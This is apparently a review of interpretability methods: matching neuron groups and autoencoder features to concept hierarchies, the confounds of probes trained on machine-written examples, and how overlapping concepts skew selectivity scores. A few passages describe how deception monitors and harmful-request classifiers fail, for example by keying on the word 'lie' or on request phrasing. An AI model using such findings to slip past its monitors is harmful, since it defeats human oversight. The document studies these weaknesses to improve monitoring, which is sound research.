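Tasks in the same domain often look alike, so some of the overlap could come from shared wording or format. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two worked examples, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the templates for those seven and for six of the social tasks.

Han and colleagues tried to rule out wording as the explanation by clustering the tasks by prompt similarity. The best of four similarity measures reached an adjusted Rand index of only 0.39. Domain still predicted neuron overlap when they controlled for each measure, but its coefficient was much smaller with sentence embeddings (0.14) than with the model's own word vectors (0.42). So wording probably explains some but not all of the overlap.

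Han and colleagues also repeated the analysis on GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019 that can do most of the language tasks but almost none of the reasoning. The analysis separated language from everything else, but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another. They conclude that the divisions depend on a model's ability to do the tasks. The comparison is useful but not decisive, because GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer to both prompts in a pair. That left the method little to measure on the reasoning tasks, regardless of what causes the overlap in larger models.

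Han and colleagues clustered tasks by the neurons the tasks share, so none of this directly tests neuron groups. People chose the tasks and assigned them to domains. Many of the tasks have never been tried in a brain scanner, and the researchers describe the assignments as hypotheses. Someone could still test unsupervised groups against the four domains by checking whether each group's neurons come mainly from one domain's top neurons, and comparing the result with random groups from the same layers.

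### When both outcomes are ambiguous

A neuron group that matches nothing in a human classification may be meaningless, or the classification may lack the right category. A group that responds to dolphins, sharks and submarines would match no category in biological classification, yet "things that move underwater" describes it well. The ConceptX cluster of places and their adjectives is a real example of a meaningful group without a matching category.

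A concept is no use for judging the groups if even a classifier trained on the whole layer can't detect it. If the classifier detects the concept but no group does, the layer contains the information but the grouping has not isolated it. It also helps to measure how well people agree on the labels, because no group should be expected to match labels that people can't apply consistently.

A good match with broad categories is also ambiguous. Suppose a network has a perfect group of neurons for physical reasoning, and a researcher splits it at random into ten smaller groups. Each smaller group still matches "physical reasoning". A test with four domains can't detect that the split is meaningless, but a test with finer categories, such as floating and melting, might.

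*Bag of Dims* (Nalagatla) used a longer list, made without WordNet, of 175 hand-picked categories ranging from animals to grammar, with 50 example words each. In four language models, the entries of the residual stream separated every category from other words better than they separated at least 95% of random sets of 50 words. But this is an easy comparison, because random words have nothing in common. Separating similar categories, such as terriers and poodles, would be a much better test of fine concepts.

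### Testing the hierarchy itself

A taxonomy also predicts which concepts should resemble one another. For example, terriers should be closer to poodles than to owls. To test this, a researcher can record every group's mean response to each concept and define the distance between two concepts as one minus the correlation of their responses. These distances should increase with the number of links between the concepts in the tree.

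Suppose a tree has two branches, with terrier and poodle under "dog" and robin and owl under "bird". Any two of these four animals are two links apart if they share a branch and four if they don't.

| Pair | Links in the tree | Distance between responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| terrier, poodle | 2 | 0.2 |
| robin, owl | 2 | 0.3 |
| terrier, robin | 4 | 0.8 |
| terrier, owl | 4 | 0.9 |
| poodle, robin | 4 | 0.7 |
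| poodle, owl | 4 | 0.8 |

The two columns have a correlation of 0.97, but a tree with four leaves is too small for this to be strong evidence. To find out how easily the correlation could arise by chance, the researcher keeps the shape of the tree, shuffles the leaves and recalculates the correlation. Four leaves can form only three different trees of this shape, so the correct one would have the highest correlation by luck a third of the time. Eight leaves in a tree that splits in two at every level can form 315, which is enough for a useful test.

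Shuffling all the leaves of the tree can still give a baseline that is too easy to beat. If the groups separate animals from plants but not dogs from birds, the real tree will usually beat the shuffled ones. Shuffling the leaves only within the animal branch tests the finer divisions there.

Fedzechkina and colleagues tested hierarchies by counting shared expert neurons instead of measuring distance. They wrote ten small hierarchies by hand because they considered many of WordNet's links unintuitive. For each category, they took the neurons that were experts for all four members, such as "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah", and calculated how many were also experts for the category name.

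| Category | Real members | Four unrelated concepts | Members of a random category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animal | 42% | 1% | 8% |
| Occupation | 32% | 3% | 6% |
| Vehicle | 74% | 6% | 15% |
| Sport | 76% | 9% | 13% |

The real hierarchies did clearly better than both kinds of shuffled hierarchy. But an animal story is likely to be about a dog or a horse, so the sentences for "animal" and "dog" may overlap, and neither shuffle controls for this. The pairs also show less of a hierarchy than the table suggests. For example, "motorcycle" shared more experts with "bicycle" than with "vehicle".

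Other tests look at individual inputs. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, set out seven requirements for a hierarchy of learned features, two of which transfer easily to neuron groups:

- When a specific unit is active, the general one should be too. An image that activates "tennis racket" should also activate "tennis".
- When a general unit is active, at least one of its specific units usually should be as well.

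They found that sparse autoencoders trained on images often broke such rules because of absorption, in which the specific feature activates in place of the general one. In the milder form, the general feature gets weaker as the specific one gets stronger.

The first requirement is easy to satisfy by accident. A group that is active on 90% of all images will be active on about 90% of images of tennis rackets, whatever it responds to. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* therefore recommends reporting the size of the upper neuron with any such hierarchy.

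### Hierarchies in directions

Most research on hierarchies in language models has studied directions in a model's vectors, not groups of neurons. In an influential early study, Park and colleagues used WordNet to examine the unembedding, the table of vectors a model uses to score possible next tokens. They found that moving from a general concept to a specific one adds a component roughly at right angles to the general concept's vector. If "animal" is (1, 0), then "bird" could be (1, 1) and "fish" (1, −1). Going from "bird" to "fish" changes the second number but keeps the animal component the same.

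Nava and Wyart offer a simpler explanation for this geometry. They found that words closer together in WordNet appear near each other in text more often. In their tree of organisms, each extra link cut a measure of this association by about 71%. They proved that this pattern is enough to produce vectors that first separate plants from animals, then make finer distinctions, such as birds from fish. The same structure appeared in Gemma 2B and in word2vec, a much simpler method that learns word vectors from co-occurrence. Agreement with WordNet is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned a taxonomy rather than patterns of co-occurrence, and researchers should control for co-occurrence even when people made the tree.

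In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues went beyond the unembedding and single-token words, studying the middle layers of four models using locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. For each level of a hierarchy, they fitted a linear map between the vectors of children, such as "Osaka", and their parents, such as "Japan". For locations, they fitted the maps on data from Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa.

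The maps identified the correct parent 53% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and domain. The information was concentrated in about 150 to 250 of several thousand dimensions. Sakata and colleagues then edited the vectors to change the model's answer, for example so that the model would say Paris is part of Germany. This worked in 12% to 75% of cases. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, the maps were right 80% of the time, but the edits worked only 12% of the time.

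Finding a hierarchy in a model's vectors also doesn't mean that any group of neurons corresponds to a concept. Suppose the animal vectors above are the activations of two neurons, and rotate them all by 45 degrees:

| Concept | Original activations | After rotation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| animal | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| bird | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| fish | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) |

The rotation keeps all the distances and angles the same, so the hierarchy is equally easy to find in the directions. But the first neuron, which originally responded equally to everything in the table, now doesn't respond to birds and responds most strongly to fish. In a layer with thousands of neurons, a rotation can spread every concept over all of them, leaving no meaningful groups.

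In two image models, Nalagatla selected the neurons that fired most specifically for each category, then checked whether the vectors they add to the residual stream matched the category's usual pattern of positive and negative entries. The signs matched on 50% of entries in one model and 52% in the other, about the same as for random neurons. Grouping neurons by when they fire would therefore reveal little about how these models write categories into the residual stream.

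Researchers can also use rotation as a null comparison for neuron groups. They rotate a layer's activations at random, then repeat the grouping and matching. If the rotated groups fit WordNet as well as the real ones do, the match comes from the layer as a whole, not from its individual neurons.

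## What do classifiers learn from automatically written examples?

Many researchers now ask a language model to write the positive and negative examples for a concept classifier. This is quick, and nobody has to label the texts afterward, because a text written to show grief gets the label "grief". But the positive and negative texts usually differ in other ways too, and the classifier can learn any of those differences instead of the concept. This can happen even when people wrote the list of concepts.

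### How researchers generate examples

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used one of the more careful methods of generating examples. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 one-paragraph stories, 12 for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. They told Claude to convey the emotion through actions, body language, dialogue and circumstances, without naming the emotion or using direct synonyms.

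They then averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. This gives one direction per emotion, which can be used much like a trained probe.

### What else separates the two sets

The most obvious cue a classifier can learn is the concept's own name. Unless the name is banned, most stories about grief would probably contain "grief" or "grieving". Short prompts have the same problem. Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *GPT and Prejudice*, labelled sparse autoencoder units using 665 curated prompts such as "His wife", which counts as an example of marriage. A unit that responds only to the word "wife" would do well on that prompt.

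Stories that are not allowed to name an emotion still use stock phrases to convey it. Sofroniew and colleagues published five sample stories for each of several emotions. In two of the five for "nervous", someone wipes sweaty palms on their jeans. Four of the five for "surprised" mention a slack jaw or an open mouth, and three of the five for "calm" use the word "steady". Five stories is a small sample, and these are reasonable signs of the emotions, but a classifier trained on many such stories could miss a surprised person whose mouth stays shut.

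Length, tone and format can also reveal the label. A request for stories about deception tends to produce plots with conflict, while a request for honest conversations may produce small talk, which is shorter and duller. If the negatives are even easier to distinguish, such as recipes, the classifier only has to detect that people are talking.

Comparing generated positives with natural negatives is riskier, because generated text has distinctive patterns. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* describes research in which human text was much less predictable than stories by language models. Six of the 40 sample stories for eight of Claude's emotions have a character called Marcus. This is harmless when all the stories come from Claude, since Marcus is calm in some and desperate in others. If the negatives were news articles, his name would help a classifier identify the emotional texts.

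A classifier trained on automatically written examples may partly become a detector of machine-written text, and such detectors can fail badly on new material. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) tested one that confidently labelled most human-written text from unfamiliar domains as machine-generated.

### How a keyword gets the name "deception"

Suppose researchers ask a language model for 200 conversations in which someone deceives another person and 200 in which everyone is honest. The model makes the deception obvious by having someone mention it, so 190 of the deceptive conversations contain a form of the word "lie". Only four of the honest ones do. (These numbers are invented.)

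The network has two relevant neuron groups. One, the word group, fires whenever a form of "lie" appears. The other, the deception group, fires on 80% of deceptive conversations and 10% of honest ones, whatever words they contain.

| | Generated conversations | Everyday conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deceptive ones with a form of "lie" | 95% | 10% |
| Honest ones with a form of "lie" | 2% | 5% |
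| Firing ratio of the word group | 47.5 | 2 |
| Firing ratio of the deception group | 8 | 8 |
| Accuracy of a rule that only looks for the word | 96.5% | 52.5% |

Let each group's activation be 1 when it fires and 0 when it doesn't. If the two groups fire independently within each set, the best linear classifier for the generated conversations has weights of 6.8 on the word group and 3.6 on the deception group, and a constant of −4.5. The total is 2.3 when only the word group fires, so the classifier labels the conversation "deceptive", and −0.9 when only the deception group fires, so it labels the conversation "honest". It therefore labels every conversation the same way as the keyword rule.

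The researchers would choose the word group under either matching rule, because it has about two-thirds of the classifier's weight and by far the higher firing ratio. They name it "deception", although another group in the network fits that name much better. A monitor based on the word group would miss 90% of everyday deceptions.

Keywords are easy for a classifier to find. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a linear classifier can readily identify the current token from activations in a model's earliest layers.

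*Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a case of this kind of mislabelling. It searched a Llama model for the sparse autoencoder features that responded most strongly to particular emotions. The top feature for "excitement" promoted words like "festival" and "concert", the one for "boredom" promoted "wait" and "waiting", and the one for "confusion" promoted "street" and "sidewalk". These features seem to represent the settings in which the emotions occurred.

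### Keyword baselines

The keyword rule in the example uses no information from inside the network, yet it matches the classifier's accuracy of 96.5%. Comparing the two reveals the problem before anyone names a group. The match doesn't prove that the classifier uses the keyword, because a better cue could happen to give the same answers. Testing this requires conversations that contain the keyword without the concept, or the concept without the keyword. The generated set has only 14 of these, so researchers would have to write more.

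Researchers often don't know the keyword in advance. They can train a baseline on the frequencies of all the words in each text, usually with TF-IDF, which gives less weight to words that appear in many texts. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) compared such a baseline with a probe that sorts descriptions into ten emotions:

| Method | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Guessing | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
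| Word frequencies only | 54.6% |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6% |

In a study of exam-style questions sorted by the kind of thinking they require, a word-frequency baseline reached 73% accuracy, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Word frequencies alone therefore achieve 83% of the probe's advantage over guessing, and only the last nine percentage points are evidence of anything beyond vocabulary.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) went further and changed the texts. They trained classifiers to separate malicious requests from harmless ones, using published datasets rather than generated examples. The classifiers were over 98% accurate on held-out requests from the same datasets, but a simple method based on word counts usually exceeded 95%.

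GPT-4o then replaced the harmful content in malicious requests but kept the phrasing, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers recognised only 8% to 37% of these requests as harmless. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, they recognised 83% to 100%. The classifiers had apparently learned how malicious requests in these datasets are worded.

Results on other datasets were just as bad. Classifiers trained on ForbiddenQuestions caught at most 7.5% of the malicious requests in HarmBench, another standard dataset. Format may be part of the reason, since the malicious training examples were questions and the harmless ones were mostly instructions, while HarmBench consists largely of instructions.

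Probes sometimes predict the correct label even when a request's wording is misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to predict which capabilities a request calls for, then tested them on 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording. The probes were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for baselines that used only the text.

Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, found that probes for emotion can also survive without keywords. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 short scenes that contain no emotion words, such as a table set for two beside a small urn. Probes trained on crowdsourced texts full of emotion words had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.94 on these scenes, depending on the model. Probes trained on the scenes scored 0.92 to 0.96 on the crowdsourced texts. The first kind of probe had therefore learned more than keywords, but still relied on them somewhat,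 especially in the smallest models. (The two sets also differ in author and style, so keywords may not explain the whole gap.)

Keeman found that in four of the six models, the representations of the texts clustered more by which set they came from than by emotion. An unsupervised grouping algorithm given both sets could easily find groups that correspond to style before any that correspond to an emotion such as grief.

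### Names that depend on the dataset

This problem predates generated text. It also affected the BERT neuron whose apparent meaning changed between collections. To see how common such changes are, Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences into five bands by each neuron's activation and checked whether each of 915 frequent tokens became steadily more or less common from band to band. Chance alone would produce this pattern for 1.7% of neuron–token pairs.

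Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of pairs showed the pattern, but only 1.9% showed it in all four. That is still far more than chance would produce, so some of the relationships were general. But most of those found in one dataset did not hold in all of the other three.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, found the same problem in an image classifier that recognises scenes. They used the same method to name 123 neurons twice, once with each of two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. Sixty neurons got very different names. Neuron 239, for example, got the name "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The method can only choose names that are in the collection it uses, which explains some of the disagreement. Neurons that respond to both things probably explain little of it, because the name from one collection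 usually scored below the method's threshold on the other.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also trained classifiers for 32 concepts on each collection. Both sets worked well, with average AUROCs of about 0.92 and 0.88, but the two weight vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.08 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Correlated neurons probably account for some of the difference, but it would still affect a matching rule based on the share of weight.

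### From generated text to other text

Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured directly how well generated examples prepare a probe for other text. Four language models wrote conversations for three concepts. The general prompt gave only a definition and one contrasting pair of examples, while the detailed prompt also described the kinds of conversation in the test data. Checkervarty trained probes on Gemma-3-27B-IT with 590 generated conversations and tested them on 14 existing collections, including medical transcripts and chatbot conversations. (Some collections contain templated or machine-written replies, so this is not purely a test on natural text.)

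The table gives the range of AUROCs across the four generators:

| Concept | General prompt | Detailed prompt | Trained on the test collections' own data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The situation is high-stakes | 0.84–0.90 | 0.93–0.95 | 0.98 |
| The reply could harm someone | 0.87–0.89 | 0.86–0.91 | at least 0.98 |
| The reply follows the instruction | 0.67–0.79 | 0.71–0.93 | 0.98 |

The last column shows that the network contains the information, so the shortfall comes from the generated examples. Generating more of them often didn't help. With Llama's conversations from the general prompt, the instruction probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 with 80 examples to 0.71 with 590. This drop is consistent with the probe learning Llama's habits, though the experiment doesn't establish the cause. Checkervarty also used a small set of real conversations to decide when to stop training, so researchers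 without real conversations might get worse results.

The choice of generator can also change a scientific conclusion. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the emotion-story method on two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, using one set of stories written by each. It compared the two main axes of variation among the emotion directions with human ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is).

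| Model studied | Correlation with valence, Apertus stories | Correlation with valence, Gemma stories | Correlation with arousal, Apertus stories | Correlation with arousal, Gemma stories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.41 |

These are the highest values at any layer. The result for valence holds with either set of stories, but someone with only the Apertus stories would probably conclude that arousal plays almost no part in how these models organise emotions. Gemma's stories gave higher correlations in both models, so the difference isn't due to each model working best with stories it wrote.

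*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) used 205,200 new stories written by Claude. It appropriately limits its conclusion to how a Gemma model represents emotion as Claude portrays it in fiction, rather than emotion in ordinary text.

When the property is simple, a classifier trained on artificial examples can work almost as well on natural text. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026), a probe trained on isolated words had an AUROC of 0.94 on other isolated words and 0.91 on new words inside Wikipedia sentences. The probe was tested on an early layer of Llama 2 7B, where the surrounding sentence has had little effect yet.

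### Why generate examples at all?

Natural examples of many important concepts are scarce. If one conversation in 1,000 involves deception, researchers would have to read about 200,000 conversations to find 200 examples, and they would miss any deception that also fooled them. *Psychological Concept Neurons* relied on 60 human-written questionnaire items to cover five personality traits. A language model can write as many examples as needed, in equal numbers for each class.

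Generated examples can also include contrasts that are rare in ordinary text, where grief and funerals appear together and a classifier can confuse them. Sofroniew and colleagues used the same 100 topics for every emotion, so a classifier could not use the topic to identify the emotion. They also tested their emotion directions on sentences that differed only in a number, such as the dose of Tylenol someone had taken for back pain. The directions responded to whether the dose was dangerous, which could not be determined from keywords.

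Natural text also has misleading cues. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal photographs and 0.5% of those in ADE20k, an unplanned difference. With generated examples, researchers can at least change the prompt when they discover a misleading cue.

### Better example sets

The most direct remedy is to use minimal pairs, in which two texts are identical except for the concept. For example, a seller tells a buyer that a car's brakes are fine. In one version the seller knows they are faulty, and in the other the seller has just had them repaired. Most of Checkervarty's test sets for harmful replies pair one question with a harmful and a harmless answer, so a probe that only recognises dangerous topics does no better than chance. Researchers can also vary a suspected keyword independently of the concept, by writing deceptive and honest conversations both with and without "lie".

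When exact pairs are impossible, the two sets of examples should at least match in length, vocabulary and level of detail. Keeman worried that the emotional scenes were just more vivid than the neutral ones, and so tested the probe on 24 neutral scenes with similar detail and sentence structure. The probe gave them an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional. But matching examples after they are generated may not be enough. Checkervarty filtered generated conversations by wording and shape, and this made no difference to the probes.

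Training on text from several generators doesn't reliably improve probes. When Checkervarty pooled conversations from the four models, the probes improved for high-stakes situations, stayed the same for harmful replies and got worse for instruction-following. Training on one model's texts and testing on another's is probably a better use of a second generator, because it reveals patterns that the two models' texts don't share.

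Natural held-out text is the best test, and a small sample is enough. With 100 labelled examples, a measured accuracy of 80% has a standard error of four percentage points, so a working classifier is easy to distinguish from one that has dropped to 52.5%. Sofroniew and colleagues ran their emotion directions over large collections of documents and chat logs, and confirmed that the strongest responses were to text with the corresponding emotion. This check is useful, but it doesn't measure how many emotional passages the directions missed.

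People should also read a sample of the generated texts. Sofroniew and colleagues checked ten stories for each of 30 emotions, about 0.15% of the total, to confirm that the stories showed the intended emotion. This kind of check may not reveal a cue that the stories share, such as sweaty palms. Readers are more likely to notice one if they compare positive and negative examples side by side and try to guess the label from anything except the concept.

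Finally, the test texts should come in several formats, much as Wu and colleagues compared digits with number words. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes perform poorly on very long inputs and many-turn conversations. With Checkervarty's detailed prompts, the high-stakes probes averaged 0.98 on medical transcripts but only 0.82 on records of a model using software tools.

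Researchers should use natural text to repeat both the classifier's accuracy test and the matching of neuron groups to concepts. In the deception example, repeating the matching lowers the word group's ratio from 47.5 to 2, while the deception group's stays at 8, so the deception group correctly gets the name.

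## What happens to the results when concepts overlap?

Concepts are rarely separate, even in good natural text. Every dog is an animal, most hospital stories mention doctors, and reports about biology and prisons both use the word "cell". A selectivity ratio changes when some of the comparison passages are about related concepts.

### Dogs among other animals

Suppose a group's mean activation is 0.6 on text about any animal and 0.1 on all other text. A researcher scores the group for "dog" by dividing its mean activation on dog text by its average across ten other concepts, weighted equally. If n of those ten are animals, the ratio is 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.05n).

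| Animals among the ten comparison concepts | Mean elsewhere | Ratio for "dog" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.10 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 0.55 | 1.1 |

The group behaves the same way in every row. A researcher whose list contains cats, taxes and furniture would probably report a dog group, while one with a detailed list of animals would report a group with no preference. Both would be wrong, because the group responds to animals in general. A group that responded only to dogs, with the same two activation levels, would score 6 in every row.

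### Doctors in hospitals

When concepts appear together, a group can get a high ratio for a concept it doesn't respond to. Suppose a group averages 1.0 on passages that mention a doctor and 0.1 on all others. If 80% of hospital passages and 5% of other passages mention a doctor, the group averages 0.82 on hospital passages and 0.145 elsewhere. Its ratio for "hospital" is 5.7, even though mentioning a hospital without a doctor has no effect on it.

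Co-occurrence can also lower the ratio for the right concept. If the researcher scores the group for "doctor" against hospitals and nine unrelated concepts, the mean elsewhere is 0.172 and the ratio is 5.8, whereas it would be 10 without the hospital passages.

Shared wording can produce the same numbers as inclusion. A group that responds to the word "cell" might average 0.6 on biology and prison reports and 0.1 on everything else. Its ratio for "biology" is 6 if the list leaves out prisons and 4 if prisons are one of the ten comparison concepts, the same as the animal group's ratios for "dog". But this group responds to a word with two meanings, not a broader concept. Testing it on biology passages that avoid the word would show this, since it would average 0.1 on them.

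### Why one-to-one matching fails

One-to-one assignment uses each group and each concept only once, so "animal" and "dog" can't both be matched to the same group, even if it detects both. Suppose group 1 responds to animals and has an AUROC of 0.95 for "animal" and 0.80 for "dog", while group 2 has 0.60 for "animal" and 0.55 for "dog". Matching group 1 to "animal" and group 2 to "dog" gives the highest total AUROC, although group 2 barely detects dogs.

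If group 2's score for "animal" were 0.80 instead of 0.60, the best assignment would reverse, and group 1 would be matched to "dog" without any change in its activations. In fact, group 1 detects both concepts and no group separates dogs from other animals, but a one-to-one assignment can't represent that.

Some neurons seem to serve several levels of a hierarchy. Wang, Lee and Qi (2022), in *HINT*, trained classifiers for WordNet concepts on the activations of VGG-19, a network for classifying photographs. They then measured each neuron's contribution to each classifier by randomising its activations together with those of various other neurons. One neuron contributed the most to "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", and also contributed to "canine". VGG-19's training labels were narrow categories such as "husky", so it had not been trained directly on the broader ones.

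"Bird" and "car" also shared neurons, so not all the sharing followed the hierarchy. The bird classifier responded to car wheels. The researchers listed the ten highest-scoring neurons for each concept, even if the network had none dedicated to that concept.

### Absorption and splitting

Most of the evidence about overlap comes from the features of sparse autoencoders rather than from neurons. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features for the first letter of a word in Gemma-2-2B. One feature seemed to mean "starts with S" and detected such words with an F1 of 0.81. But it did not fire on the word "short", and a feature specific to "short" fired instead.

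The "short" feature signalled the letter in place of the main feature. Its direction aligned with a probe for S only about a fifth as closely as the main feature's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Removing it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". When Chanin and colleagues first took out the part of the feature that pointed along the probe, removing the rest had no significant effect.

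When a specific concept occurs only alongside a more general one, the autoencoder's feature for the general concept can switch off whenever the specific concept is present. Chanin and colleagues called this absorption and traced it to the penalty that keeps few features active at once. Suppose a general concept is present in 25% of inputs, and a specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. With one feature for each concept, an average of 0.30 features are active per input. If the specific feature also carries the general concept's information, the general feature can switch off when both concepts are present, and the average falls to 0.25. The autoencoder can still reproduce the activations perfectly. When Chanin and colleagues trained a small autoencoder on artificial data with these frequencies, absorption appeared, but it did not appear when the concepts occurred independently.

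A feature can have a high firing ratio even when other features have absorbed many of its cases. If a feature fires on every word that starts with S and on 1% of other words, its ratio is 100. If other features absorb 35% of the S words, the ratio is still 65, and it doesn't show which words the feature misses. This could be a serious problem for a monitor, since the missed cases may all be of one kind.

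Splitting, where one concept has two or more features, is a milder problem. Chanin and colleagues found separate features for words starting with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L". To detect splits, they trained one probe on the best k features and another on the best k + 1, and counted a split if the second probe's F1 was more than 0.03 higher. *Tree SAE* (2026), which describes a later autoencoder with a built-in hierarchy, uses the same test. If half the L words are uppercase, the uppercase feature's ratio for "starts with L" is about half what the two features would score together. Scoring the two features as one group solves this.

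### The effect of the autoencoder's settings

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* repeated the first-letter experiment on 36 autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B. These are the averages for three of them, which have the same design and number of features but differ in how many features can be active at once:

| Active features per token | How often the letter's main features fire when a more specific one does | Tokens on which only a specific feature fires | Letters for which the top letter feature fires on at least half the tokens |
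| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 41% | 35% | 0.3 |
| 160 | 91% | 4% | 1.0 |
| 640 | 99% | 0% | 8.9 |

With 40 active features, the specific features often replace the general one. With 160, the features look like a neat hierarchy. With 640, the supposed letter feature responds to about nine letters. The language model is the same in all three cases, so these differences come from the autoencoders.

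The study also disputes the usual description of absorption as a specific concept replacing the general one that contains it. None of 7,067 absorbing features was contained in the corresponding letter feature, and about half of the tokens they fired on didn't start with the letter. One feature absorbed 306 words starting with S, but it seems to represent "st" anywhere in a word, including in "RestController". That concept overlaps with "starts with S", but neither contains the other.

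Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculated when a shared feature gives a lower loss than separate ones. They also call this absorption, although here the general feature replaces the specific ones. Suppose k related concepts, such as species of animal, appear at once. Each consists of a shared part plus an individual part of size α, and each active feature adds λ to the loss.

- Separate features cost λk and leave no error.
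- One shared feature costs λ and leaves an error of α²k, because it loses the individual parts.

The shared feature therefore gives a lower loss when λ is above α²k/(k − 1). With α = 0.5 and five animals in the same text, the threshold is 0.31. With only one animal, sharing never lowers the loss, because it doesn't reduce the number of active features and still leaves an error. This comparison leaves out mixtures of shared and separate features, which trained autoencoders can also use.

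Zhang and colleagues tested a consequence of this theory on WordNet families in autoencoders for Pythia-160M. Their measure ranked new families in roughly the predicted order, with rank correlations of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11 after controlling for family size. None of 500 sets of randomly mixed families did as well. But the random families didn't match the real ones in word frequency and similarity of wording, so shared vocabulary could still explain the result. Adding a family's general direction to the model's activations had the same median effect on the general category as adding a specific direction, so that experiment can't show which level a direction belongs to.

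### Hierarchies read off from activations

If a feature for CNN fires only when a feature for news media does, this might suggest that the model treats CNN as a kind of news medium. *A Geometric View* tested this inference. It counted one feature as below another if at least 70% of the tokens that activate the first also activate the second, and paired each feature with the smallest one above it.

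A language model described each feature in a pair, then judged which new tokens fitted each description. A pair passed if the broad feature's description fitted the narrow feature's tokens and the narrow feature's description did not fit the rest of the broad feature's tokens.

| Share of tokens that activate the broader feature | Pairs tested | Pairs that passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 1% | 40 | 70% |
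| 1% to 10% | 37 | 32% |
| Over 10% | 37 | 3% |

No pair passed when the researchers replaced the broader feature with an unrelated one of the same size. The samples are small, but the difference between 70% and 3% is far too large to be luck. Of the features that were below another, 87% were below one that fires on more than 10% of tokens, so most hierarchies inferred this way would be false. Keeping only pairs whose broader feature is small gives much more reliable results.

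The study also started from human concepts and looked for matching features. It matched each concept to the smallest feature that fires on at least 70% of the concept's tokens, then checked pairs in which one concept includes the other, such as words starting with "s" and words starting with "st". Of 58,104 such pairs across the 36 autoencoders, only 0.8% had features nested in the same way. In 39%, both concepts matched effectively the same feature. In 29%, neither feature contained the other, and in most of the rest, the larger concept had no usable feature.

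In one autoencoder, for example, words starting with "tw" activate the feature for T, as they should, but also the feature for W, which responds to a W near the start of a word. The matching rule selects the W feature because it is smaller, so "tw" words are matched to W instead of T. A neuron group could fail a hierarchy test for the same reason if the rule selects only one match for a concept that activates several groups.

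These results come from isolated words and mostly concern spelling, and the thresholds were set by hand. Lists of words with related meanings did somewhat better, but only 12% of pairs such as "weekdays" and "time" were properly nested.

### Features that make sense only as a set

Some concepts have no feature of their own but are easy to recognise from a combination of features. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for autoencoder features that fire on the same tokens, using Jaccard overlap so that very common features would not dominate.

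One set of features in Gemma-2-2B responds to the word "of" in phrases about quantity. A central feature fires for all of these phrases, and others respond to particular ones like "one of", "some of" and "all of". The "some of" feature is stronger than the "all of" feature for "many of", but weaker for "almost all of". A researcher who scored each feature separately for "almost all of" might find two mediocre matches and miss that the features' relative strength identifies the phrase.

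*A Geometric View* studied 120 pairs of features that fire together at least five times as often as chance. For 37 of them, a short description fitted the shared tokens well, with an F1 above 0.7. A language model classified 14 of these overlaps as the obvious common meaning of the two features, 16 as part of that meaning, and seven as new concepts. In one of the seven, a feature for forms of "add" and another for verbs of arranging and sorting overlapped on verbs such as "insert" and "delete". The language model could not describe any pattern in six of the 120 overlaps.

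Some of this overlap probably comes from the autoencoders. Clarke and colleagues found that co-occurring sets became smaller and rarer as the number of features grew. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that an autoencoder with too few features merges parts of correlated concepts. Such an autoencoder could blend the concepts of hospitals and doctors even if the language model represents them separately.

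### Labels for every concept

The simplest improvement is to label each passage for every concept on the list instead of giving it one topic. A hospital passage that mentions a doctor then counts as an example of both, and the researcher can leave it out of the comparison for "doctor". This restores the doctor group's ratio to 10. The researcher can also score "hospital" using only passages without doctors, where the ratio is 1.

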